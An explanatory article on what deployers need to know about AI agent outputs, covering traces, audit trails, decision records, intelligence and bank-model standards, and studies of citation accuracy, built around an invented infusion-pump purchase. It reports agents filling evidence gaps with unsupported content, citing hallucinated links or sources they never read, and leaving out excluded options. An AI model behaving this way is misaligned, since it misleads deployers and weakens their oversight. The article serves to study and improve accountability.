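# Transparency of AI agent outputs: recording data sources, assumptions and excluded options

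## What is a transparent agent output?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools such as search engines, databases or payment systems. Its output is what it delivers at the end, such as a document, a recommendation, or a completed action like an order. An output is transparent to the extent that the organization using the agent (the deployer) can find out which sources the agent used, what it assumed, and which alternatives it left out. An assumption is anything the output depends on that is neither given in the instructions nor established by a source. An excluded option is an alternative missing from the output, whether the agent never found it, filtered it out, ranked it lower, or tried it and gave up.

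Very little of this information has to appear in the output itself. Transparency depends on both the output and the records behind it, so a one-line answer with a good record can be more transparent than a forty-page report full of references.

*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) points out that programmers have so far written most of an application's logic in advance. Someone who wants to know why such a program rejected an invoice can, at least in principle, read the code. An agent, however, chooses its steps while it runs. Anthropic made this distinction in 2024, describing workflows as systems in which models and tools follow predefined code paths, and agents as systems in which the model directs its own process and tool use. To learn which path an agent took, a deployer therefore needs a record of that particular run.

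### An invented example: 1,000 infusion pumps

Suppose a hospital group needs 1,000 infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and fluids to patients at a controlled rate. It asks an agent which of nine suppliers to use. The agent writes a report recommending supplier A, at $2.90 million, over supplier B, at $3.05 million.

The report does not state the agent's assumption that a pump has a service life of three years, and a different figure might put B ahead. It also does not explain how six of the nine suppliers dropped out before the cost comparison. Every sentence in the report may still be true, and a purchasing manager could check the prices, redo the subtraction, get the same $150,000, and find nothing wrong.

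### How a run works

Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*, a commentary on the country's official guidance, lists five parts of an agent: a model, instructions that define the agent's role and limits, a memory, a capacity for planning, and tools.

A run is a loop through these parts. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce it to three actions: search, fetch and stop. A search returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, an address and a snippet. A fetch returns the content of one page. At every step the model receives the original question and the history of its actions and their results, then picks the next action. When it picks "stop", it writes the answer.

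The model usually decides when an agent has gathered enough information. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) prints the instructions of a working search agent, which tell the model to review its memory and plan, then either call a tool or deliver the answer. It should answer only once it is confident that it has all the necessary information. Developers often also set a hard limit, such as a maximum number of iterations, according to an Anthropic passage that Willison quotes in *Building effective agents*. A search can therefore end because the model judged the evidence sufficient or because it reached the limit, and the finished text may read the same either way.

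Commercial products differ in speed and citation style, but *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of such tools, finds them converging on one cycle: plan, retrieve, read, update, synthesize. The "update" step matters most for transparency. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) models it with a research state that holds the current plan, the evidence so far and any intermediate notes. Each action produces a result, and the result changes the state:

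new state = U(old state, action, result)

report = G(final state)

The second line has a consequence that is easy to miss. The report depends on the final state alone, and the history counts only insofar as the state still contains it. If the agent discards a supplier at step 12 and keeps no note of it, the writing step has nothing to report, however candid the model might be. (A system that appends everything to its state avoids this, until the material outgrows what the model can read at once.)

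Some systems also divide the task among several agents. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a design in which an orchestrator plans the work, several reader agents extract snippets from documents in parallel, an aggregator condenses the snippets into mini-reports, and a separate writer produces the final text. The material is condensed twice before it reaches the writer, and a detail such as a footnote on a supplier's page can be lost at either step.

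### Where sources, assumptions and exclusions enter

The instruction comes first, and its omissions matter as much as its contents. The hospital group named nine suppliers and a quantity but gave no service life, so the agent had to assume one to compare costs.

An agent can start excluding options when it plans the task. If it decides to screen suppliers before pricing them, it will never price some of them. More drop out during search and retrieval, sometimes for reasons unrelated to merit. Yu and colleagues analysed runs of MiroThinker-30B, a fairly small open-weight model, on two sets of hard web-search questions. Anti-bot defences blocked the agent in 392 of 4,666 steps (8%) on the English set and 437 of 6,170 (7%) on the Chinese one. A supplier whose price list is behind such a defence could drop out of the comparison before the agent has assessed its pumps.

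Sources enter at the same stage. A "source" may be a page the agent read in full or one it saw only as a snippet in the search results. On the English questions, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini relied on snippets without opening the pages in 20 of 100 tasks.

An agent makes assumptions when it needs a value it doesn't have, often late in the task, when it assembles the report. The same study examined two report-writing systems on 100 tasks each and found content that the retrieved evidence did not support in 25 reports from a system built on GPT-5 and 80 from one built on the smaller Step-3.5-Flash. Typically, the task required a complete structure, the evidence was incomplete, and the model filled the gap with what it had learned in training. A three-year service life could easily get into a report that way. The counts deserve some caution because GPT-5 graded all the reports, including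 those from the system built on it. Stronger models have also appeared since, so the rates may well be lower now, but unsourced values still get into reports the same way.

The finished text tends to merge steps that were separate during the run. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) recorded a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, while it added a function to a software library. After the first version passed its tests, the agent checked how neighbouring functions handle missing data, added a safeguard and wrote a second test for it. The finished code combines both stages in one function, and the closing message reported a single passing test run. This did no harm, but a reader of the result could not have told which behaviour the agent had designed at the start and which it had added later, or which test covered what. The pump report likewise presents a comparison of costs without showing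 the earlier screening as a separate step.

### Documenting a model and documenting an output

Agent vendors already publish model cards, datasheets and system cards, which describe what went into a model's training, how it scored on tests, and where its makers expect it to fail. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes these documents as curated, static summaries of a system as it stood at one release.

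The hospital group can learn from such a document how often the model makes some kinds of error, but not whether this recommendation contains one. The vendor wrote the card before anyone asked about pumps, and the same card would have accompanied a recommendation of supplier B.

One item, the model's version, connects the two kinds of documentation, because the deployer needs it to know which model card applies. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) argues that recording which task fed which is not enough when a model chooses the path. To explain the choice, a reader may also need the model's identifier and version, the exact input, the settings, and the rule that turned the model's answer into an action.

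Proof of origin is also different from transparency. Watermarks and similar marks, developed largely in response to deepfakes, help to establish where a file came from and whether anyone has altered it. *Trust by design* (Wee, 2026) contrasts this authenticity with accountability, which requires an account of what a system did and under whose authority. The pump report could have a valid certificate of origin and still not mention the six suppliers.

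### Trace, audit trail and decision record

The trace is the raw, step-by-step record of one run's prompts, retrieved material, tool calls, results and any reasoning the model makes visible. Engineers collect traces mainly to find bugs. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), a paper on an open-source research assistant, cites a survey that found no shared scheme for what an agent run should record. Traces can therefore leave out important details. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that shows an agent called a database but omits the query and the data that came back.

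A complete trace also has a limit, because it shows what each step did but not what the step relied on. If the pump trace shows that the agent opened a page from a fourth supplier and never returned to it, a reader can't tell whether the agent rejected that supplier or lost track of it. *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026) makes a related distinction between the facts that governed an action and those that the agent merely retrieved. A trace includes both without separating them.

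An audit trail is a protected, time-ordered record from which a third party can reconstruct what happened. The idea is much older than AI agents. One definition in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, requires a chronological record "sufficient to enable the reconstruction and examination" of events from inception to result. Its definition of an audit log requires less. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for payment cards, treats the two terms as synonyms but requires that the trail be independently verifiable. For language models, Ojewale and colleagues add that the trail should be tamper-evident, meaning that anyone can detect later changes, and that it should include approvals and waivers alongside technical events.

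An audit trail is useful for showing the sequence of events. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent reads customer records and sends an email. The log records neither the policy check that blocked the first draft nor the human approval of the second. Without these events, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the policy or tried to get around it.

A decision record is a short, structured account of one choice, covering the options, sources, assumptions, rules applied and reasons. The trade publication TechTarget calls something similar a "decision trail" and says it should preserve what the human reviewer saw and who owned the final decision. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) derives ten questions that such a record should answer. They include obvious ones, such as who decided and on what material, and less obvious ones, such as why the matter was not already settled,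 what the decision does *not* establish, and what must stay true for it to hold. Answering that last question would have revealed the three-year service life.

The weakness of a decision record is that somebody has to write it. Brandes shows with constructed examples that a false record can pass every automatic check on its form. If the agent writes the record after the fact, the record is just another agent output. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, instead propose capturing intent, observation and inference at every step, along with each revision of the plan and the reason for it. This brings the record closer to what happened during the run, but the model's stated reasons may still not match what produced its choice.

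Applied to the pumps, the three records divide the work roughly as follows.

| Question | Trace | Audit trail | Decision record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which supplier pages did the agent open? | Yes, if the log kept the tool calls in full | Yes, if the trail includes them | Only those that its writer listed |
| Has anyone changed the record since? | Usually no answer | Yes | No answer without outside protection |
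| Who approved the purchase? | Only if approval happened inside the run | Yes | Yes, if its writer named the person |
| Why three years? | Only if visible reasoning mentions it | Same as the trace | Yes, if its writer noticed the assumption |
| Was A the right choice? | No | No | No |

Brandes separates the quality of a record from the merits of the decision, so the bottom row is not a defect. Brandes also notes that a good record of a bad decision allows a reviewer to find the error.

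### Institutional risk

Institutional risk is loss, legal breach or harm to others that results from relying or acting on an output. The hospital group could overpay for years or use an unsuitable pump on a patient. If procurement rules apply to the group, it could also break them if it cannot explain what happened to six bidders.

Relying and acting differ in who takes the last step. The group relies on the output when a manager reads the report and signs the contract. If the agent instead places the order itself through the purchasing system, the output is the act, and no one reads anything first unless the deployer has built in a pause.

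The risk remains even when a person signs off on the output. Ojewale and colleagues describe two invented cases in which people kept formal authority. In the first, a bank's assistant answers questions about mortgages while loan officers make the lending decisions. A customer follows its guidance and later learns from the underwriters that the recommended product doesn't suit their income. In the second, clinicians in a health system sign visit notes drafted by an assistant, and months later the safety office notices delayed follow-up of abnormal test results. In both cases, investigators can't start until they know which version and settings were in use at the time. Ojewale and colleagues write that in many real organizations these details are scattered across configuration files, vendor documents and email threads.

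Risk in this sense is different from error. If nobody uses a wrong report, the group loses only the price of the run. Supplier A may be the best of the nine, but if the law requires the group to give the losing bidders reasons and it has none, the group is still in breach.

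## What does an organization need to know before relying on an output?

Organizations relied on other people's analysis long before AI agents existed, and some set rules for what that analysis must disclose. US intelligence agencies, bank supervisors and courts developed such rules because they faced the hospital group's problem, in which the person who must act on a conclusion has not seen the work behind it.

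### What intelligence analysts must disclose

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, sets out nine "tradecraft" standards in its *Analytic Standards* (2015). Five of them bear directly on agent outputs: those on sources, uncertainty, assumptions, alternatives and changes of judgment. Congress demanded analytic standards in a 2004 reform act because the agencies had failed to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001 and had badly misjudged Iraq's weapons programmes in an October 2002 estimate. ODNI first issued the standards in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203, and the 2015 document is a later version.

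Analysts must identify the sources behind a judgment and describe whatever affects their quality, such as age, completeness, access to the facts, motive and possible bias. Quality depends on the claim, so Supplier A's brochure is a good source for the company's list price but a poor one for how often its pumps fail.

ODNI separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is how probable an event is, and the directive assigns each term a range, such as 55 to 80% for "likely" and 80 to 95% for "very likely". Confidence is how good the basis for the judgment is. An analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. The directive bars analysts from combining a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence. If an agent writes that it is "fairly confident" A is cheaper, the manager can't tell whether it is unsure because the prices are close or because the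 evidence is thin.

An output has to distinguish its assumptions from the evidence. The directive defines assumptions as suppositions that frame or support an argument. Analysts should state them when the argument depends on them or when they fill an important gap in the information, and should explain what happens to the judgment if an assumption is wrong.

The pump report shows why that explanation matters. Suppose A's pumps cost $2.00 million to buy and $0.30 million a year to maintain, while B's cost $2.45 million to buy and $0.20 million a year to maintain. Over three years the totals are $2.90 million and $3.05 million, as in the report. But B costs only $0.45 million more to buy and saves $0.10 million a year, so the totals are equal at 4.5 years and B is cheaper after that. "We assumed three years" discloses the assumption, but "A is cheaper only if the pumps last less than four and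 a half years" is far more useful, especially to a manager whose present pumps are eight years old.

ODNI defines analysis of alternatives as evaluating different hypotheses about what is happening or might happen. Supplier A's low price, for example, could mean that A manufactures efficiently, or that A is clearing stock of a pump it will soon stop supporting. Under the standard, an analyst would have to consider both explanations. The directive does not address rejected courses of action, such as buying from one of the other eight suppliers.

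Analysts must also explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones on the same topic. This requirement suits agents well. If the hospital group repeated the task in three months and got supplier B, it would need to know whether the prices had changed or only the model.

A companion directive, ICD 206 (ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*), requires analysts to cite a source each time a judgment, an alternative hypothesis or a confidence level depends on it. They should cite the most original source that is usable. The directive also strongly encourages a short statement describing the sources' overall strengths and weaknesses, which sources matter most, and where they conflict.

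The directive discourages exhaustive lists of sources, and analysts may not add optional background references just to show how widely they searched. An agent that appends sixty links to a report would do roughly what the directive warns against. The restriction keeps the product readable, but it also prevents readers from seeing which material the analyst consulted and set aside. For an agent, that information belongs in the records behind the output.

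Some sources change or disappear. When an analyst cites a web posting or a phone call, ODNI requires the agency to keep a record of it for at least one year. If the judgment has a stated time horizon, the agency keeps the record for that period or for five years, whichever is shorter. A supplier's online price list can also change or disappear, so a month later the hospital group may be unable to check the $2.90 million figure without a copy of the list.

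ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires agencies, where relevant, to design and deploy AI so that their staff can still follow ICD 203 and ICD 206. Agencies must keep outputs traceable to inputs as far as practicable, and staff must be able to challenge and reject the AI's recommendations. Federal News Network reported that a separate citation standard from December 2024 covers AI-generated material. In a commentary for open-source investigators, Pangea Research explains that this standard treats an AI tool as a source in its own right. Readers therefore need details such as the model version, prompt and settings, because changing any of these can change the answer.

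### Bank models and rejected alternatives

In 2011 two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance known as SR 11-7 on the models banks use to score borrowers, value assets and estimate losses. Supervisors have since withdrawn it, but its account of what can go wrong is still useful. A model can contain errors, or a bank can use a sound model for the wrong purpose. Under the guidance, documentation should therefore be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it works, its limitations and its key assumptions. A bank that buys a model should still obtain evidence of testing from the vendor, even if the code is secret.

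SR 11-7 also introduced the term "effective challenge" for critical review by people who understand the model, have some independence from its developers, and have enough influence to get it changed. The guidance covers the model and its uses, so a bank could meet it without explaining any single result in terms a reader can follow. For agents, its main addition is the question of whether an agent suits the task. If an agent performed well when the hospital group tested it on office furniture, that doesn't show it can compare medical devices.

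The rule on rejected courses of action comes from the US Supreme Court's decision in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). A federal safety standard had required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts. Manufacturers planned to use automatic belts in nearly all cars, and many of those belts were easy to detach. In 1981 the road safety agency concluded that the belts might not save many lives and revoked the whole requirement.

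The Court ruled that this was arbitrary. Even if the agency was right about the belts, it had not considered keeping the rule and requiring airbags. The Court also refused to rely on reasons the agency's lawyers supplied afterwards, since an agency has to defend its decision on the grounds it gave when it acted.

An obvious worry is that nobody can explain every option they did not choose. The Court accepted this: an agency need not consider every conceivable alternative, but airbags were already part of the existing rule. That suggests a workable limit for agents. The hospital group named nine suppliers in its instructions, so it should get a reason for each of the eight that the agent did not recommend. It has a much weaker claim to an explanation about a tenth supplier that nobody mentioned, though it would still help to know whether the agent looked for one. (The ruling binds federal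 agencies, not hospitals or companies, so it serves here only as a model of what a reasonable explanation includes.)

### Do such standards improve analysis?

*ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018) identifies three assumptions behind ICD 203: that people can apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture the key elements of good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgments. The three researchers and seven colleagues then tested the first assumption in an experiment published in 2019.

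Fifteen raters scored 64 reports on invented intelligence problems over four working days, after two hours of training. All had experience of marking essays and had completed, or were working towards, a research degree. They used ODNI's rating scale without the criterion on changes from earlier analysis, which did not apply. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when differences in scores come from the reports rather than from the raters. Values below 0.40 count as poor agreement.

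A single rater's score had a reliability of 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.50. The average of two raters reached 0.50, three raters 0.61, and all fifteen 0.90. The improvement does not mean that people in larger groups agreed more with each other. They scored alone, and a standard formula predicts the effect of averaging:

reliability of the average of n raters = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

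Reliability is r = 0.366 for one rater and 0.90 for the average of 15 raters, because averaging cancels individual quirks. If a deployer has only one manager check an output against a list of this kind, another manager may reach a quite different verdict.

The wording of the list also matters. When the researchers dropped the criterion on "effective visual information", which raters found hard to apply, the reliability of three raters rose from 0.61 to 0.76. Requiring a reason for each rejected supplier is probably better than asking whether the report "considers alternatives well".

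The raters also complained that the scale rewarded reports for having headings and separate sections even when the content was weak. One described a report that scored highly without addressing the question. Humans wrote these reports, and the problem could easily be worse with language models, which readily produce tidy sections on assumptions and alternatives.

The experiment is limited because its raters were new to intelligence work and its problems came with all the necessary information. More fundamentally, raters can agree with one another and still be wrong about which reports are well reasoned.

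Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, came closer to testing accuracy. In the technique named in the title, the analyst draws up a grid of hypotheses and evidence, marks where they conflict, and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. The researchers randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to do a task with or without the technique, and knew the correct probabilities for that task. Analysts trained in the technique did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) was mixed, and it may have made judgments less consistent and less accurate.

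That result gives little reason to expect that a procedure for considering alternatives will improve the analysis itself. It weakens the case for disclosure less, because ICD 203 does not prescribe this technique and the experiment did not test whether a list of rejected alternatives helps the person who receives the report.

Practitioners view the standards more favorably than these experiments would suggest. According to National Intelligence University (2024), supporters and many critics agree that ICD 203 improved on what came before, raising the minimum quality of analysis if not the quality of the best work. This is a professional judgment rather than a measurement. A better argument for disclosure is that a manager can't correct for a three-year service life without knowing that the agent assumed it. Whether reviewers catch more errors when they have this information is a separate,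 empirical question.

### Two current lists for agents

FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in financial services, publishes an AI governance framework. The framework's mitigation 21, *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, lists what an organization should log about an agent's decisions. The list includes the input data (with its sources, timestamps and quality indicators), the business rules the agent considered, the reasons for the values it passed to its tools, the outcome, and any human input or approval. It also includes why the agent selected particular tools and rejected others.

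FINOS expects more detailed records as the stakes and the agent's autonomy increase. At Tier 0, for low-stakes work under human oversight, the organization keeps basic security logs and a written risk analysis that justifies such limited logging. Tier 1 adds inputs, tool calls and outcomes, which show what happened but not why. At Tier 2, for decisions with significant business impact, the agent must write out its reasoning before each tool call, with confidence scores and an analysis of alternatives "when feasible". Tier 3, for high-risk transactions and fully autonomous systems, adds the complete context and protection against undetected changes. Some vendors hide part of their models' reasoning, so organizations that use those models cannot fully reach Tier 3, however much they spend.

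A $2.90 million purchase would seem to belong at Tier 2 at least. Even so, a log could meet all of FINOS's requirements about tools without explaining why the agent dropped six suppliers. Those requirements cover the reason for using web search instead of a procurement database, but dropping the suppliers was a decision, which FINOS requires the log to explain only where feasible.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out research priorities for AI safety and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report gives ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Under the principle of auditability, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a run.

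Developers should log inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and outcomes, together with traces of the agent's reasoning. Bengio and colleagues specify that these traces should include how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected, and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. The last requirement is ambitious because an ordinary trace does not show this influence, and the principle does not include a method for determining it. According to their report, Google captures intermediate reasoning steps only "where feasible".

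The two lists also assign the work differently. FINOS addresses its requirements to the organization and varies them with the stakes. Bengio and colleagues divide the duties between developers and deployers. Developers build the logging and an interface through which users can inspect what the agent did, while deployers configure the logs for their own use, protect them and monitor them. The hospital group can ask for rejected plans, but it may depend on its vendor to have recorded them.

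A record of the plans an agent rejected may not show which suppliers it rejected. For example, an agent might abandon a plan to request written quotes and look up list prices instead. That change would be worth knowing about, but the log of it may not include supplier F.

Neither FINOS nor the auditability principle lists assumptions among the items to record. An assumption might turn up in the reasoning, or in the reasons FINOS wants recorded for parameter values if the agent passed "3 years" to a calculator. But the older standards for human analysis and bank models require the author to identify key assumptions, and a deployer of agents needs to know them at least as much.

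### The information a deployer needs

The following table combines these requirements and applies them to the pump purchase. The details in the last column are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Information | Question it answers | Error that goes unseen without it | In the pump example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What exactly did we ask for? | A good answer to the wrong question | Choose among nine suppliers of 1,000 pumps; no service life given |
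| System version and tested uses | Which system did this, and does it suit the task? | A known fault, or use on a task it handles badly | Model version, settings and run date; the group had tested it only on furniture |
| Permissions | What could the agent see and do? | Blocked access that looks like absent evidence; action beyond its authority | It could read public web pages but not the group's repair records, and could not place orders |
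| Sources | What does each important claim rest on? | An outdated, second-hand or biased source | A's price comes from an old online list, B's from a current written quote |
| Assumptions | What did the agent supply itself, and what if it is wrong? | A conclusion that reverses under another plausible value | Three-year service life; B is cheaper beyond 4.5 years |
| Rules applied | By what criteria did it choose? | A criterion that nobody in the organization would accept | Lowest total cost, after a screen for published prices |
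| Excluded options | What else was available, and why did it drop out? | A better option lost for reasons unrelated to merit | Six suppliers failed the screen, two of them because their sites blocked the agent |
| Uncertainty | How likely is the conclusion, and how good is its basis? | A narrow or poorly supported lead that looks decisive | A leads by 5%, but its price may be out of date |
| Actions taken | What did the agent change outside the report? | A side effect or commitment that nobody noticed | None in this run |
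| Human approvals | Who accepted the result, and what had they seen? | Approval without the information that mattered | The purchasing manager signed after seeing the costs but not the list of six |

Several rows are useful only when read together. Excluding suppliers for having no published price seems reasonable until the permissions row shows that the agent could not open two of the sites. The 5% lead might be adequate if both prices were equally current, but the sources row shows that they weren't.

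Permissions should have their own row because they limit the evidence an agent can use, and people tend to think of them only as a security matter. An agent without access to the group's repair records may truthfully report that it found no sign of problems with A's pumps, even if the group's own engineers have replaced dozens of them.

The row on approvals needs at least a name and a date. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller record for consequential decisions about AI. It would include who made the decision, who was behind the evidence, any objections raised beforehand, whether there was still a way to halt or reverse the decision, and the eventual outcome. The proposal is meant mainly for AI laboratories, and a purchasing department may not need every part, but the point about timing applies to both. If someone logs an objection only after the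 contract is signed, the record shows that the objection existed but not that it could have changed anything.

The report itself needs to include only some of the ten items. The manager who signs the contract should see the assumption that could reverse the result, the excluded suppliers with a reason for each, and the weakness of A's price. The model's version and settings and the copies of the web pages can stay in the underlying record, provided readers can find them from the report.

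### What a low-stakes use can leave out

The stakes of a task depend on more than its subject. Suppose a member of staff asks the same agent for a few pump manufacturers to invite to an informal demonstration. A mistake would do little harm, the group can invite another manufacturer next week, and the staff member can check each company's website in a minute. Here the group can omit reasons for each exclusion, detailed descriptions of source quality, a statement of uncertainty, formal approval and archived copies of the web pages.

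The organization should still keep the instructions, the links to sources and the model version, since they are easy to keep and allow someone to repeat the task. The output should also state any assumption that determines the answer. For example, the staff member should know if the agent considered only manufacturers with a local office.

FINOS goes further at Tier 0 and accepts human oversight, such as code review in software development, in place of a detailed trail. That works when the reviewer can test the output directly, as a programmer can by running the code. It works less well for a recommendation, because a reviewer could not discover the six missing suppliers by rereading the pump report.

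The record can leave out permissions and actions only when the agent has no power to act. If the agent that draws up the invitation list can also send emails or make payments, a trivial task may lead to a real commitment, so the group needs to know what the agent could do and what it did.

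## Can the sources an agent cites be trusted?

Suppose the pump report puts the purchase price of A's pumps at $2.00 million and links to a page on A's website. The link may be dead, or may never have worked. It may lead to a page that gives no price for an order of this size. The page may give the price but be three years old. Or the page may be current and give the price, but the agent may have taken the figure from somewhere else and added the link afterwards.

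A citation raises four questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, whether it is good enough for the purpose, and whether the agent actually used it. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on AI and health misinformation, covers the first three. It argues that the links usually displayed often establish only whether a source exists, and sometimes not even that. A manager can click the link to check that the source exists and read it to check that it supports the claim. To check whether the agent used the source, the manager needs a record of the run, and even that may not be enough.

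### Does the source exist?

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten commercial models and agents cited in answers to 100 research questions. When an address failed, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They classed the address as stale if the archive had a copy, since the page had once existed, and as hallucinated if it did not.

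Between 5% and 18% of the addresses failed, depending on the system, and 3% to 13% had probably never existed. The archive is incomplete, so a few of these may be real pages that it never saved. On average, the two research agents hallucinated a larger share of addresses than the eight models with simple web search (10.7% against 4.8%), but the rate was much higher for Google's agent (13.3%) than for OpenAI's (3.5%). Rao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, though they could not confirm this from outside.

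This problem is fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a small link-checking program, the share of failed links in its answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the same program but kept proposing links it had flagged. A deployer can avoid that by running the program on the agent's answer after the agent has finished.

A citation that passes such a check may still not support the claim, however. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,863 citations that agents gave in answers to open biomedical questions. Only about 35 (0.7%) pointed to records that did not exist, but 15.9% of the rest did not support the claim.

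### Does the source support the claim?

Researchers usually measure support with two ratios. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim beside them. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a source that have a citation which supports them. Suppose the pump report makes ten factual claims and has eight citations. Six of the citations support the claim beside them, but two of those six support the same claim, so only five claims have support:

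precision = 6 / 8 = 75%

recall = 5 / 10 = 50%

Precision or recall can mislead on its own. A report with one correctly cited claim and nine uncited ones would have a precision of 100% but a recall of 10%.

Both ratios also count every claim equally. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that was asked how long a character in the novel *The Choice* was in a coma. Its answer had citations for the word "novel" and for the title, but none for "three months", the only thing the question asked for. The pump report could likewise have a source for each supplier's address and none for the service life.

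These measures go back to the first AI search engines. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) used human raters to assess four of these engines and found an average precision of 74.5%.

A later and larger test, SourceCheckup, covered medical answers. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 800 questions, seven models and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. An earlier version of the paper, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), describes the procedure. GPT-4 wrote each question from a medical web page, split the tested model's answer into single statements, and compared every statement with every source the model had listed. A statement passed if any of those sources supported it. On a sample of 284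 pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time.

That rule is lenient, since the model did not have to match each statement to the right source. Even so, between 50% and 90% of answers in the 2025 study lacked full support, depending on the model. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements had no support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement.

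These two figures suggest that the failures cluster in the same answers. If they were independent, only about 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported (0.7 to the power of 5), rather than half. Answers in the earlier version averaged between four and five statements, so the comparison is roughly fair. A reviewer who finds one bad citation in an answer therefore has good reason to check the others.

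For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists rather than a model assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. The journalists came from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. The EBU reported serious sourcing problems in 31% of answers, including missing, misleading and incorrect attributions. Gemini raised this average considerably. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, 72% of Gemini's answers had a significant sourcing problem, compared with less than 25% for each of the other assistants.

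News assistants mostly give short answers, whereas a research agent may write dozens of pages. In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to nine public search and research systems in August 2025. They broke each answer into statements and recorded which sources each statement cited and which sources supported it. "Citation accuracy", their name for precision, is the share of citations whose source supports the statement. "Citation thoroughness" is the share of all pairs of a statement and a supporting source that the answer cites. In their worked example, four of seven citations are accurate and there are ten supporting pairs, so accuracy is 4/7 and thoroughness is 4/10.

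GPT-5's research mode had the highest citation accuracy of the research agents, at 79.1%, and its listed sources failed to support 12.5% of its relevant statements. Perplexity's research mode had a citation accuracy of 58.0%, but its listed sources failed to support 97.5% of its relevant statements. These two Perplexity figures seem inconsistent unless most of the accurate citations belonged to statements that the judge had marked as irrelevant. The judge was a language model, GPT-5 by default, and its verdicts on support correlated only moderately (0.62) with those of human annotators. Any bias the judge had towards GPT-5's text can't explain all the results, because GPT-5 with ordinary web search had the lowest citation accuracy of all, at 31.4%.

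YouChat's research mode listed 57 sources per answer on average but cited only a third of them in the text. The length of a source list doesn't show how well the sources support the answer. US intelligence analysts are not allowed to pad their reports with uncited sources.

The widest of the 2026 tests, *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), ran 14 models as research agents on questions from a set of 130. Among the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the cited page supported the specific claim in only 39% of cases for GPT-5 Mini, 48% for GPT-5.4 and 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A working link to a page about infusion pumps is therefore little evidence that the price an agent gives for one is right.

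Onweller and colleagues also varied how much searching the agent could do. As the limit rose from 2 tool calls to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, but the links worked as well as before. They suspect that a model with more passages to combine is more likely to mix up which fact came from which page.

The exact percentages should be read with caution. A language model judged whether sources supported the claims, after the researchers had calibrated it against 50 to 100 manual checks. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so some failures may be sentences that the agent never meant the source to cover. Newer models have since come out. The fall with search depth is more reliable than the exact percentages, because the same judge and software scored every depth. A deployer shouldn't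 assume that a run of 150 steps produces better references than a short one.

### Is the source good enough?

A source can fully support a claim and still be a poor basis for a decision. *When fluency outpaces provenance* lists what to check in health: a study's design, how current it is, which population it covers, and the authority of the institution behind it. For the pumps, a failure rate from a trial with patients at home may not hold on a busy ward. None of the tests above measured whether a source suits the decision, and this would be difficult to automate because the answer depends on what the deployer wants to do.

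Another problem is that agents may cite an original source they know only at second hand. In a small pilot, *The Interface Is Downstream* (2026) traced 33 citations and found that 20 named a source the agent had never retrieved. The agent had instead read a summary that credited the source. The reviewer found that the summary had supplied the whole claim in 16 cases and part of it in the other four.

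If an agent cites an original source after reading only a summary of it, any error in the summary will appear under the original's name. Citing the original looks like good practice because intelligence analysts are asked to cite the most original source they can use, but an analyst would have had to read it. In one pilot answer, the agent disclosed that it was relying on the summary, but a simple count of citations did not reflect this.

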